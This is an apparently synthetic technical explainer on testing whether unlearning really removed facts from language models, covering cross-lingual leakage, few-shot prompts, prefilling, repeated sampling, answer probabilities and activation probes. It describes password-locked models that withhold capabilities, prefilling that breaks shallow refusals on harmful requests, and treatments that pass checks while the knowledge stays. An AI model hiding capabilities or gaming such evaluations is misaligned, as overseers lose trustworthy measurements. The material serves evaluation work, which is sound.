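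A model taught facts in English scored 93 on English questions, and unlearning them in English lowered that score by 90 points. Unlearning the same facts in German lowered it by only 17 points, in Turkish by 16, in Russian by 13 and in Chinese by 7, so a developer who unlearned the facts only in German would leave most of the knowledge accessible in English. Unlearning in English was the most effective, but in a model taught in Turkish, it only cut the Turkish score from 99 to 44.

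The language of a treated model's answers can also hide what it knows. Before any unlearning, the model taught in English scored only 11 when Xiang and colleagues asked questions in German and it replied in German. When they told it to reply in English, its score rose by 61 points. It understood the German questions and knew the facts, but it couldn't express them in German. A tester should therefore vary the languages of the question and the answer separately.

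In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught Aya-Expanse 8B the TOFU authors in ten languages, then unlearned two of those authors in one language. Forgetting also stayed mostly within that language, with some transfer between related languages such as English and French. Three unlearning methods, including gradient difference and NPO, produced similar patterns, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.92.

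Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test, in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, covering 174 combinations of language and script. They measured what was left after unlearning with the recovery fraction, computed on the probability of the right answer. They stopped each treatment once it had closed 95% of the gap between the original model and the reference in the treated language, so that forgetting in that language was about equal across methods. The table shows the results for the other languages.

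| Method | Other languages with at least 90% of the gap closed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 18% | 75% |
| SimNPO | 30% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 71% | 26% |

Most of the languages with the worst leakage have little text online, but Russian and Chinese were also among them. Gradient difference again needs a caveat because it overshot, on average pushing the answers below the level of the never-taught reference.

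Changing the script of a question can be enough to reveal a fact that a model seemed to have unlearned. In one example, Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn a fact using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer to such a question fell from 0.54 to below 0.001. For the same question in Hindi's usual script, the probability was still 0.96.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, unlearned translated TOFU facts in every language but one and tested the one left out. Every held-out language showed more forgetting than it did after unlearning in a single language. But when Skow and colleagues treated three languages out of six, the other three kept between 25% and 54% of the original access on average, depending on the model and the group of languages. Even the best choice of three left between 20%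 and 46%. Treating all six did more damage to the facts the model was meant to keep and to its writing in general.

Peleg and colleagues saw a much smaller effect. After their broader treatment in English, adding questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other jailbreaks raised the share of recoverable facts by at most two percentage points. But that increase excludes facts the other questions had already recovered, and French and Spanish are close to English, so this is weak evidence about Hindi or Swahili.

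Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* that models often mix languages in their replies after unlearning only in English. Scoring replies by matching their words with a reference answer can then miss knowledge they contain. It is safer to score the content of a reply, whatever its language.

### Leakage or weak language skill?

A low score in another language could mean that the forgetting carried over, that the model was already poor at the language, or that the treatment reduced its ability in that language. Lizzo and Heck had this problem with Llama 2 and an early Mistral model, which are poor at Spanish. They judged that results from such models provide little evidence about cross-lingual forgetting.

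The remedy is to ask control questions in the same language. Unlike the untaught facts used as controls earlier, these concern facts that the model learned in the same way and should have kept. If the treatment worked as intended, scores should fall much further on the forget questions than on the controls. The excess drop measures this:

$$\text{excess drop}=(F_{\text{original}}-F_{\text{treated}})-(C_{\text{original}}-C_{\text{treated}}),$$

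where $F$ is the score on forget questions and $C$ the score on control questions.

Suppose a developer treats a model in English. An assessor writes 200 forget questions and 200 control questions, then translates both sets into Spanish and Swahili. The scores below are invented.

| Language | Forget questions, original → treated | Control questions, original → treated | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|
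| English | 90% → 10% | 90% → 86% | 76 points |
| Spanish | 80% → 62% | 80% → 76% | 14 points |
| Swahili | 30% → 12% | 30% → 12% | 0 points |

The Spanish result is a leak, because the treated model still answers 62% of the forget questions and lost only 14 points more on them than on the controls.

In Swahili, the model lost as much on the controls as on the target questions, so its Swahili has got worse. Its 12% on the target questions therefore can't show whether it has forgotten the facts, even though that is close to the 10% it scored in English. The assessor could ask in Swahili again and let the model reply in English. Starting with a language in which the original model scores well would also help.

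A score of 30% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. On 40 questions, the size of TOFU's smallest forget set, the standard error is about 7 points, which would make the Swahili comparison inconclusive.

Scores on control questions close to the forget set can fall because the treatment removed too much, even if the model's ability in the language is intact. In Peleg and colleagues' tests, the untreated model answered 44% of questions about the shuttle itself, as opposed to the accident. After treatment on direct questions, the NPO model answered 16%, and the RMU and gradient difference models answered none. Shao and colleagues paired each forget fact with a similar one about a neighbouring topic, such as Hurricane Milton for Hurricane Helene, and found that a model could score almost normally on a general multilingual benchmark while losing much of this neighbouring knowledge.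 An assessor therefore also needs controls on unrelated topics, with the same form and difficulty. If only the near controls fall, the treatment was too broad. If both sets fall, the model has probably lost some of its ability in the language.

### What a pass is worth

The check takes few resources and requires only the ability to send the model questions, though judging the size of a leak also requires the original model's scores. Most of the work is writing variants and checking translations. A success is strong evidence that the capability is present, because a paraphrase or translation that keeps the meaning adds almost no information. If the model gives a written answer that a model never taught the material would be unlikely to guess, that establishes the capability without a control comparison.

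Failing to recover a capability by rewording, translating or reformatting the questions is weak evidence that it is absent. None of Jang and colleagues' variants had much effect on Zephyr treated with RMU, but Łucki and colleagues' optimised string got far more right answers from Zephyr treated with the same method. Even if the string itself supplied part of that gain, the variants probably missed some capability that remained.

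A model can also pass a rewording test without losing any knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that leaves the facts in the weights and steers the model's activations away from them as it runs. A gate that compares questions by meaning triggers the steering, so paraphrases trigger it too. The method's scores on original and paraphrased questions were identical.

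Developers can also train against the check. In Peleg and colleagues' table, the broader treatment cut the share of facts recoverable after NPO from 96% to 12%, although the test used different wordings from the ones in training. Their own method trains the model to refuse, even partway through a correct answer, and left only 3% recoverable across four topics. Either result might mean that the facts were removed, or only that the suppression covers more ways of asking, and more questions of the same kinds won't show which. Developers who know what kinds of variant to expect can prepare for them, which is one reason for assessors to keep test items secret.

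## Few-shot and many-shot examples in the prompt

An assessor can also put example questions with their correct answers before the unchanged test question. This is called few-shot prompting when there are a handful of examples and many-shot prompting when there are dozens or hundreds. The examples don't change the model's weights, but they affect its activations while it processes the question, because a language model computes each word of its reply from all the text before it. When the examples are removed, the model goes back to answering as before.

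Examples might bring back a suppressed skill by showing the model what format to answer in. After five questions that are each answered with a single letter, the model will probably reply with a single letter too, where it might otherwise have declined or rambled. Ordinary models also need this kind of help. *ELICIT* (2024) studied such models and put a template before each question in its no-example condition because they did not answer properly without guidance.

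Examples also affect the quality of a model's answers. Models tend to continue a text in the way it began, so a run of correct answers makes another correct one more likely. A prompt can also lower the quality. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

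Examples on a related subject may activate knowledge that the question alone does not. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that emphasising key words in the prompt, without adding examples, recovered between 31% and 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, on average, across six unlearning methods.

### What the examples contain

Suppose a developer has trained a model on facts about an invented novelist and then used unlearning to try to remove them. The assessor wants to find out whether the model still stores her birthplace.

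Solved questions from a neighbouring topic, such as real novelists or school chemistry, do not contain the birthplace the model is being asked for. If the model answers correctly after seeing them, the answer came from its weights or from a guess.

Solved questions on the same topic, such as others about the novelist, may draw out more of the model's knowledge, but they can also reveal the answer. If the examples mention that she writes in Norwegian and sets her novels in Bergen, a model with no prior information about her may well guess Bergen. These examples therefore need a control, such as a reference model that was never taught the answer, given the same prompt.

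A prompt that includes a biography stating the birthplace does not test whether the model remembers it, because the answer is in the text. Greenblatt and colleagues make this distinction for translation. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a reasonable way to find out whether it can translate French words, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the capability. Models trained on data with the hazardous material filtered out can also use hazardous facts when a prompt provides them.

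Background text is still worth including to check whether the treated model can read about the topic. If the model can't find the birthplace in a paragraph that states it, the treatment has damaged how it processes the topic, and its failures with solved examples are weak evidence of what it remembers.

The most common misreading of this check is to mistake what a model learned from the prompt for something it already knew. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that has undergone unlearning plays a student, and a second model coaches it through several rounds of dialogue on topics such as exception handling in programming. The paper takes the student model's rising scores as confirmation that suppressed knowledge has partly come back. But a model that had never encountered exception handling would also do better after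 a lesson on it, so the rise alone does not establish suppression.

### Plotting score against the number of examples

The assessor first sets aside a pool of solved examples that share no facts with the test questions. She then scores the model with 0, 5, 50 and several hundred examples. Each larger set includes the smaller ones, so that the prompts differ mainly in length. The zero-example prompt should state the answer format. Otherwise, the change in score from 0 to 5 examples will mix the effect of learning the format with the model's knowledge of the subject. In multiple-choice examples, the correct letter should vary, since a model can otherwise raise its score by repeating the most common one.

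The choice of examples also affects the score, so the assessor should repeat the test with several random draws of examples. If she wants to report the best draw, she should choose it using separate questions, because choosing it on the test questions inflates the score. As with rewording, questions that need several steps of reasoning are worth including, because in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) they often recovered more unlearned knowledge than single-step questions.

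She then gives the same prompts to the original model, the treated model and the never-taught reference. The invented scores below are for four-choice questions with same-topic examples.

| Examples | Original | Treated | Never-taught | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 30% | 28% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 90% | 52% | 30% | 0.37 |
| 50 | 90% | 62% | 40% | 0.44 |
| 300 | 92% | 74% | 62% | 0.40 |

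Nearly all the recovery happened with the first five examples. The treated model's score kept rising as more were added, but the never-taught model improved at least as fast, so the later gains came from what the examples taught, and the recovery fraction hardly changed. Someone looking only at the treated model's score in the table might wrongly conclude that 300 examples uncovered twice as much as five.

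Without a reference model, unseen control facts can take its place, provided they are as easy to guess as the forgotten ones.

### What five examples recovered

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used examples from neighbouring topics. They treated Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B with RMU or with LLMU, a method that raises the loss on the text to be forgotten, and then tried about forty prompt changes. Seventeen of these put five solved questions from a school or professional subject before the test question. The others reworded or translated the test question. Solved examples worked best in five of the twelve combinations of model, method and subject.

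They counted a reply that gave no answer as wrong, which is why the treated models start far below the 25% expected from guessing. Dividing each score by the accuracy on answered questions gives the approximate share of questions the model answered. The last column adds a quarter of a correct answer for each unanswered question, which is what guessing would add on average.

| Model, method and test | Best examples | Score | Share answered | Score with credit for guessing |
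|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, biology | College chemistry | 12% → 40% | 20% → 62% | 32% → 49% |
| Zephyr, LLMU, biology | High-school physics | 7% → 26% | 16% → 48% | 28% → 39% |
| Llama, RMU, biology | Jurisprudence | 14% → 38% | 40% → 89% | 29% → 40% |
| Llama, RMU, WMDP biology | Elementary mathematics | 11% → 21% | 36% → 70% | 27% → 29% |
| Zephyr, RMU, WMDP cybersecurity | Professional law | 11% → 24% | 27% → 65% | 29% → 33% |

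Much of the improvement is in answer format. In the fourth row the score doubles because the model answers more questions, but its accuracy on those it answers stays at about 30%. The first three rows are better evidence of recovered knowledge, since law questions can't teach biology and the scores rise by 10 points or more even with credit for guessing. Those scores remain well below the original models' 65% to 70%. Doshi and Stickland also report the score of the best of many prompts, chosen on the test questions themselves, and give no score for the original models with the same examples, so the true recovery may be somewhat smaller.

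Jang and colleagues used five non-overlapping examples from the same topic as the WMDP biology questions and found them ineffective on models treated with RMU and ELM. The scoring may explain part of the difference from Doshi and Stickland. Zephyr treated with RMU replied with a valid letter to only 37% of the questions. It scored 14% when other replies counted as wrong, and 30% when Jang and colleagues scored the most probable letter instead. Scoring the most probable letter already captures most of the gain that examples could bring by fixing the format.

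In a third, more recent test, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, used six methods, including NPO and RMU, to make three chat models forget Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. They put five solved questions about the subject before each of 25 held-out questions, and marked a reply correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. Among the 53 treated models with results, accuracy stayed the same in 27, rose in 17 and fell in 9. The largest gain was 8 points, or two questions, and the average change was +0.4 points.

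This is weaker evidence of absence than it looks, because only about half the treated models met the paper's standard for successful unlearning. Llama-2 treated with RMU to forget Harry Potter, for example, did as well on the forget set as before, so the examples in the prompt had nothing to recover. The nine models treated with gradient ascent had the opposite problem, since their output no longer overlapped with the right answers at all. They account for nine of the 27 unchanged scores, and five examples are unlikely to repair a model in that state.

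The test is also small. Even if no answers changed from right to wrong, at least six of the 25 would have to change from wrong to right, a gain of 24 points, for a two-sided sign test to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. The pooled results make a large general effect unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a moderate recovery in any one model. The untreated models gained 4 points on average, but this doesn't show whether examples can recover a suppressed capability, because nothing had been suppressed in those models.

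### Does the kind of suppression matter?

There is good reason to think examples work better against refusal or a learned condition, such as a password, than against treatments that alter the model's representations. A prompt full of direct answers can counteract a trained habit of refusing. RMU disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text, so examples on the same topic may make matters worse by adding more of that text.

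Doshi and Stickland's results fit this argument loosely. With credit for guessing, the LLMU models gained 18 and 10 points and the RMU models 12, 2 and 4. The best examples for LLMU came from chemistry and physics, which are closer to biology than law and arithmetic, the sources of the best examples for RMU. But five hand-picked cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the biology result for RMU shows that examples can recover some performance even after a treatment of that kind.

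The other results don't fit. Jang and colleagues judge that ELM suppresses knowledge mainly at the output, so examples should have helped the ELM models, but they didn't. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, the RMU models gained 2.5 points on average and the NPO models gained 1.8. The 0.7-point difference between them is less than one question.

Examples in the prompt may not reveal a capability that a model has learned to show only under a certain condition, because training can teach the model to withhold it even when examples are present. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. For the version that answered multiple-choice questions, they included a correctly solved example in the training prompts, so the model learned to answer badly after a good example unless the password was also there.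 An assessor who tried a few examples on such a model would probably miss the capability, even though it was intact.

None of these experiments isolated plain refusal tuning, where the argument predicts the largest gains. They also used at most five examples, so they don't show whether longer prompts would do better. Adding more examples from a neighbouring topic probably stops helping early, since a model doesn't need hundreds of them to pick up a format. Long prompts seem most promising where they have to outweigh a trained habit of refusing or underperforming. With same-topic examples, a longer prompt also teaches the model more about the topic, so the control matters most for the longest prompts.

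### Cost and sensitivity

Like rewording, this check requires only permission to send the model questions and a context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) large enough for the examples. If a solved question takes about 100 tokens, a test of 1,000 questions uses 0.1 million tokens with no examples, about 5 million with 50 examples per question and about 50 million with 500. Testing several models or several sets of examples multiplies these totals. Putting the same examples before every question can let a provider reuse part of the computation, but then the result depends on a single set of examples.

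If examples from neighbouring topics clearly improve a model's score by more than format explains, that is strong evidence that the capability is present. But this check has missed capabilities that other checks found in the same models. Five examples did not help Jang and colleagues' ELM models, although the Hindi passage did. With Doshi and Stickland's best prompt, Llama treated with RMU scored 21% on the WMDP biology questions, but after fine-tuning on general web text it scored 72%, slightly above the original model.

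## Prefilled answers, repeated sampling and answer probabilities

Rewording a question or adding worked examples changes what the model reads before it answers. An assessor can also leave the question unchanged and write the opening words of the answer for the model to continue, sample a hundred answers instead of one, or measure how probable the right answer is even if the model never gives it.

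These checks rely on how a language model writes. It produces one token at a time. From the question $x$ and the tokens already written, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of the steps:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Every step depends on the tokens before it, so the first few words can decide the rest.

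### Writing the first words for the model

In prefilling, the tester writes the start of the answer and the model continues from there. Suppose a developer has trained a model to say that it knows nothing about an invented novelist. A tester asks where she was born and begins the reply with "She was born in the city of". The trained denial no longer fits, and the most natural continuation is a city.

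Refusal training is vulnerable to this because it often changes little beyond the opening of a reply, which can be enough to make a model look safe. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but starting its replies with a refusal phrase lowered that rate to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

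Qi and colleagues then compared the aligned and base models' predictions at each position in a harmful answer. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers attribute this to how models are trained. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin by complying and then stop. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, scores only what the model itself writes, so a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

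Prefilling more tokens of a harmful answer raised the aligned models' rate of harmful output from near zero to over 50%. This is good evidence that the refusal was shallow, but weaker evidence of what the models knew. GPT-4 judged whether the output was harmful, and a wrong answer can be harmful too. The prefilled tokens also came from actual answers to the requests, so they supplied some of the content.

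Two newer papers, *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) and *ShallowDefend* (2026), cite Qi and colleagues for the finding and treat it as settled, but neither independently tests it on the largest current models. Both describe methods that spread the effect of safety training over more of the answer. If developers adopt such methods, prefilling will miss more suppressed capabilities, because the model can return to refusing after a compliant start.

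### "Will not" and "cannot"

Prefilling works best on a model that has had only refusal tuning. If the model declines a question but answers correctly after the assessor writes a neutral opening for its answer, it had the ability. If it continues the opening fluently but answers incorrectly, refusal was probably not what prevented a correct answer.

After unlearning, a failed prefill is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent. NPO lowers the probability of the answer itself, and RMU disrupts the activations on which every later token depends, so both affect more than the opening. A successful prefill is still evidence that the capability remains. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, an opening that only repeated the question got the model to name the invented authors again.

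The assessor should write several openings that carry no information about the answer, and give the same ones to the original model and the never-taught reference model. Several are needed because a clumsy opening can make even a model that knows the answer continue with a wrong sentence. The check needs only one short answer per question and opening. It goes wrong mainly when an opening gives the answer away or when a model resumes refusing a sentence later.

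In late 2026, the larger problem with prefilling is finding a service that allows it. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, requests that end with a partial answer return an error from Claude 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview onwards. The guide lists avoiding unnecessary refusals among the former uses of prefilling, and an assessor would use it for a similar purpose. Earlier Claude models still accept prefilling, but Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* give 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* also rules out prefilled turns. For OpenAI, the only evidence is a user's reply in a forum thread from the GPT-4o period, *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions*, which says OpenAI's chat interface cannot continue a partial answer.

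Several other companies still offer prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* documents it using V4 Pro as the example, and Mistral's *Chat completions* describes a setting for it. Huawei Cloud (2026) supports it on models that it hosts. SiliconFlow, which also hosts models, supports it for models that answer directly, but for Qwen3 models only with their reasoning step switched off. This could affect test results, because a model that normally reasons first may do worse without that step. An assessor who has a model's weights can prefill any text.

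### Asking the same question many times

Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Such a test gives one answer per question and misses any right answer that is merely possible. If the model instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a rare right answer will turn up sooner or later. With a chance $q$ of a right answer on each attempt, the chance of at least one in $k$ attempts is

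$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

A model that answers correctly 2% of the time will nearly always fail a single attempt, but over 100 attempts it has about an 87% chance ($1-0.98^{100}$) of being right at least once.

Repeated sampling also gives an ignorant model more chances to guess right. If a reference model that was never taught the facts names the right city in 0.5% of its attempts, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts. That leaves about 47 points of the treated model's score to attribute to its own knowledge. If the reference model guesses right 1% of the time, its chance over 100 attempts rises to 63%, and only 23 points are left. As with worst-case scoring of reworded questions, the model has to write out its answers, because almost any model would guess a four-choice question right at least once.

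Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this on TOFU. They drew 200 answers to each question from Llama-3.2-1B models and estimated the share of questions with at least one right answer in $k$ attempts. If $c$ of the $n$ answers to a question are right, their estimate for it is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random set of $k$ of the answers contains a right one. Putting the observed rate $c/n$ straight into the earlier formula would give too low a figure on average.

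The table shows some of their results. RULE, their own unlearning method, repeatedly samples the model during training and adds any leaked answers to the forget set.

| Attempts | Original | Never-taught | Gradient difference | NPO | RULE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8% | 16.9% | 26.1% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 72.3% | 44.7% | 65.3% | 55.8% | 1.1% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 62.2% | 83.5% | 74.5% | 4.1% |

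The never-taught model's score also rises, from 17% to 62%, so the rising scores are weaker evidence of a failure to forget than Reisizadeh and colleagues take them to be. A model that never saw the answers can reach most of NPO's 74.5%. The recovery fraction, a better measure, rises from 0.31 with one attempt to 0.47 with 128 for NPO, and from 0.77 to 0.81 for gradient difference. The extra attempts did reveal more about the NPO model, but far less than the raw scores suggest.

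One example, from a benchmark of news articles, shows how a model can guess a right answer. The question asks which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. It contains the first two digits of the right answer, 669, and a model retrained without the article gave that answer in at least one of 64 attempts.

The model in the RULE column does not behave like one that was never taught about the authors. After 128 attempts at each question, it has given a right answer to 4% of the questions, compared with 62% for a model that knows nothing about the authors. General damage is unlikely to be the reason, because the RULE model did slightly better than the original on the material it was meant to keep. It may have learned to avoid these particular answers, or to avoid answering questions about these authors at all.

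### How much a rare answer is worth

The chance of a right answer usually varies from question to question. In July 2026 a researcher tested LUNAR, an unlearning method that retrains a single weight matrix so that the model replies "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. After LUNAR was used to make a Llama-2-7B model forget invented legal contracts, about 5% of single attempts were right, and 16 attempts found a right answer to about 30% of the questions. If every question had had a 5% chance, 16 attempts would have found a right answer to 56% of them. The right answers were therefore concentrated in some of the questions, and an assessor who extrapolates from the average rate will overestimate how many answers further sampling can find.

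The researcher then trained the model further, rewarding answers whose wording overlapped with the right ones, and the success rate on single attempts rose from 5% to 60%. That result is less clear because the reward passes information about the right answers to the model, and nobody gave the same training to a model that had never been taught the contracts. Shifting the model's activations restored 45% without using the answers or the original weights, which is better evidence that LUNAR had left the contracts in the model.

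A user who has 100 answers, two of them right, may not know which two. If she can test them quickly, as with short programs, a 2% success rate is nearly as good as a high one. In biology a test may take weeks, so the same rate helps her much less. The score for the best of many attempts is an upper limit on what she gains, while the success rate per attempt is closer to what a casual user would see. Assessors should report both.

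Repeated sampling requires only permission to send questions, but its results depend on the sampling settings. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage depended most on top-p, which limits each choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. When they set it to 0.2 on TOFU, extra attempts revealed almost nothing, because the model could never pick an improbable token. Not every service lets a tester change top-p. Anthropic's release notes warn that Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that set top-p or temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its choices. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* strongly recommends leaving both unchanged on all Gemini 3 models.

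The cost grows with the number of attempts. Sampling 200 answers to each of 1,000 questions, at 100 tokens per answer, produces 20 million tokens. That costs $400 at Anthropic's listed output price for Claude Opus 5.5, before any reasoning tokens. In practice, a program or another model must also mark the 200,000 answers. If the marker accepts 0.5% of wrong answers, 39% of questions will seem to have at least one right answer in 100 attempts, even if every answer is wrong. The same marker should therefore score the never-taught reference.

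Sampling more answers can't help if unlearning has left the model unable to write coherent text. On WMDP biology, a Zephyr-7B model treated with the unlearning method NPO scored 26% however many answers Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled, and its written answers were gibberish.

### Measuring the probability of the right answer

Sampling is an inefficient way to find improbable answers. An answer with a probability of 0.01% will appear about once in 10,000 attempts. An assessor who can see the model's probabilities can instead supply the right answer and read the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. The sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities is the answer's log-probability, which is the negative of its loss in nats. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the product is 0.04 and the log-probability is −3.2.

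A low probability for the correct answer is easy to mistake for ignorance. A model that has no information about the novelist except that she is Norwegian will spread its guesses over Norwegian cities, and Bergen, the correct answer, will get a fair share. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the forget-set answer specifically. If they lower it too far, Bergen ends up below Stavanger, Tromsø and every other plausible city. Nothing would make an ignorant model rank Bergen that low, so the model must retain some trace of the right answer.

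The test therefore has to look in both directions, which Yang and Yeung's paraphrase test did not do. A two-sided version goes as follows.

1. For each question, the assessor lists the right answer and perhaps ten wrong ones of the same kind, length and format.
2. She computes the log-probability of each under the treated model, the original model and the never-taught reference.
3. For each model, she subtracts the average for the wrong answers from the value for the right one. This margin is little affected by damage that makes all answers less probable.
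4. She subtracts the reference's margin from the treated model's, question by question.

A result clearly above zero means that the treated model still favours the right answer, while one clearly below zero means that it avoids that answer. In this invented example, the middle column is a typical probability for each wrong city.

| Model | Probability of Bergen | Probability of a wrong city | Margin (nats) | Difference from reference |
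|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Never-taught | 10% | 8% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Treated, avoids the answer | 0.01% | 8% | −6.7 | −6.9 |
| Treated, damaged | 0.01% | 0.008% | 0.2 | 0 |

The last two models give Bergen the same probability and differ only in the margin. The damaged model's zero margin isn't evidence of clean forgetting, because a model that gives every city a tiny probability no longer answers questions about birthplaces sensibly. Its scores on control questions would show that.

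Retraining alone can produce differences of about a nat on a single question, as Yang and Yeung's rebuilt references showed, so the assessor needs many questions. She should check the spread of the results as well as the average, because a model that favours half the answers and avoids the other half could average zero.

In the below-zero case, the unlearning itself could be the cause, because it shows the model the right answers in order to lower their probability. This could teach even a model that had never known the answers to avoid them. If the assessor can repeat the unlearning, she should apply it to a copy of the never-taught reference. If that copy avoids the answers just as strongly, the avoidance is no evidence that the original knowledge survived. It still leaks the answers, because anyone who can read the probabilities can pick out the one that is suspiciously low.

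The test takes little compute for someone with the weights. Scoring eleven candidate answers to each of a thousand questions takes 11,000 short passes through the model, while sampling takes 200,000 full answers. The test is much harder through a commercial interface. OpenAI offers log-probabilities for the text that its models write, but the test needs them for text that the assessor supplies. Without the weights, sampling can partly replace the test if the reference model often guesses right. If a model that was never taught the answer gives "Bergen" in 10 of 100 attempts and the treated model never does, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

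Wording is the most common source of error. A treatment may have lowered the probability of "Bergen" without changing the probability of "a city on Norway's west coast", so the assessor should repeat the test with paraphrased answers. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability depends on the reasoning text, so a figure computed without that text may not describe the model as people use it. A developer can also train a model until its margins match the reference's, and the model would then pass the test even if fine-tuning could quickly restore the answers.

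## Reading knowledge from internal activations

The checks so far use a model's output, either its text or the probabilities behind the text. An assessor who can run the model herself can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Sometimes the activations contain the right answer even though the model never gives it.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds to those numbers, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. These lists are the model's activations. GPT-2 Small, an early open model, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, while larger models have dozens of layers and thousands of numbers per token. After the last layer, a final step turns the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. A treatment that changes only the last few layers can therefore alter every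 answer while the earlier layers compute exactly what they did before.

### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) used probes to look for the birthplaces of 156 invented people, each assigned one of twelve cities. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, about 108 of these people, then used several unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, to try to remove what the models had learned about 48 of the 108. The other 48 of the 156 people were controls that no model saw.

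An assessor could run such a test in five steps.

1. She gives the model an unfinished sentence about each person, such as one ending "was born in the city of", and records the activations at the last token in every layer.
2. For each layer, she trains a classifier to predict the city from the activations. The language model itself doesn't change.
3. She tests the classifier on people who were not in its training data. Kaleem divided the people into four groups and tested each group with a classifier trained on the other three.
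4. She shuffles the cities among the people and repeats steps 2 and 3. This is the control task.
5. She repeats the original test on a never-taught reference.

The classifier learns a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each city $c$. Given the activations $h$, it assigns the city a probability of

$$P(c\mid h)=\frac{e^{w_c\cdot h+b_c}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot h+b_k}}.$$

The third step matters because a probe can memorise the answers it is trained on. With 768 numbers per person, a linear classifier can sort a few dozen people into almost any groups, even meaningless ones, so its accuracy on its training data is not evidence that the model knows the answers. For a new person, the probe has to rely on the model's activations. It may have learned from other people how "Vienna" appears there, but it can recognise Vienna for the new person only if the model has already retrieved that city.

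After shuffling, accuracy should fall to chance, one in twelve or about 8%. A higher score points to a fault in the design, such as sentences about the same person in both the training and the test data. Shuffling cannot show that some answers are easy to guess, so the assessor also needs the reference. If people with Norwegian names tend to come from Oslo, a probe can learn that from the names alone and will do equally well on a model that was never taught about any of them.

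In Kaleem's never-taught reference version of Qwen3, the probe found the right city for 10% of the forgotten people. The figure was 11% to 17% after NPO and 10% after RMU, so the birthplaces looked gone. To check that the probes could detect birthplaces that remained, Kaleem also applied NPO to only the upper layers and froze the lower ones. These models answered no better than the reference, but probes at the last layer distinguished them from it with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.89, where 0.5 means no difference. This makes the probe results for the ordinary NPO and RMU models more credible, although those models relearned the birthplaces much faster than the reference did.

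### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the activations $h_\ell$ from a middle layer $\ell$ and puts them straight through the model's final step, as if the layers in between did not exist:

$$P_\ell=\text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm rescales the activations, $W$ is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The formula produces a provisional answer for each layer, so the assessor can track the probability of the right city across layers.

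In Kaleem's partly frozen models, the right city was as visible as in the original model up to the last frozen layer, then disappeared in the layers above. A right answer that appears halfway and vanishes near the output is good evidence of suppression. The unlearning methods NPO and RMU left different patterns. NPO lowered the probability of the right city below the reference's throughout the upper half of both models, well before the output. RMU left a partial trace in Qwen3's middle layers (AUC 0.76), where the linear probe had found almost nothing.

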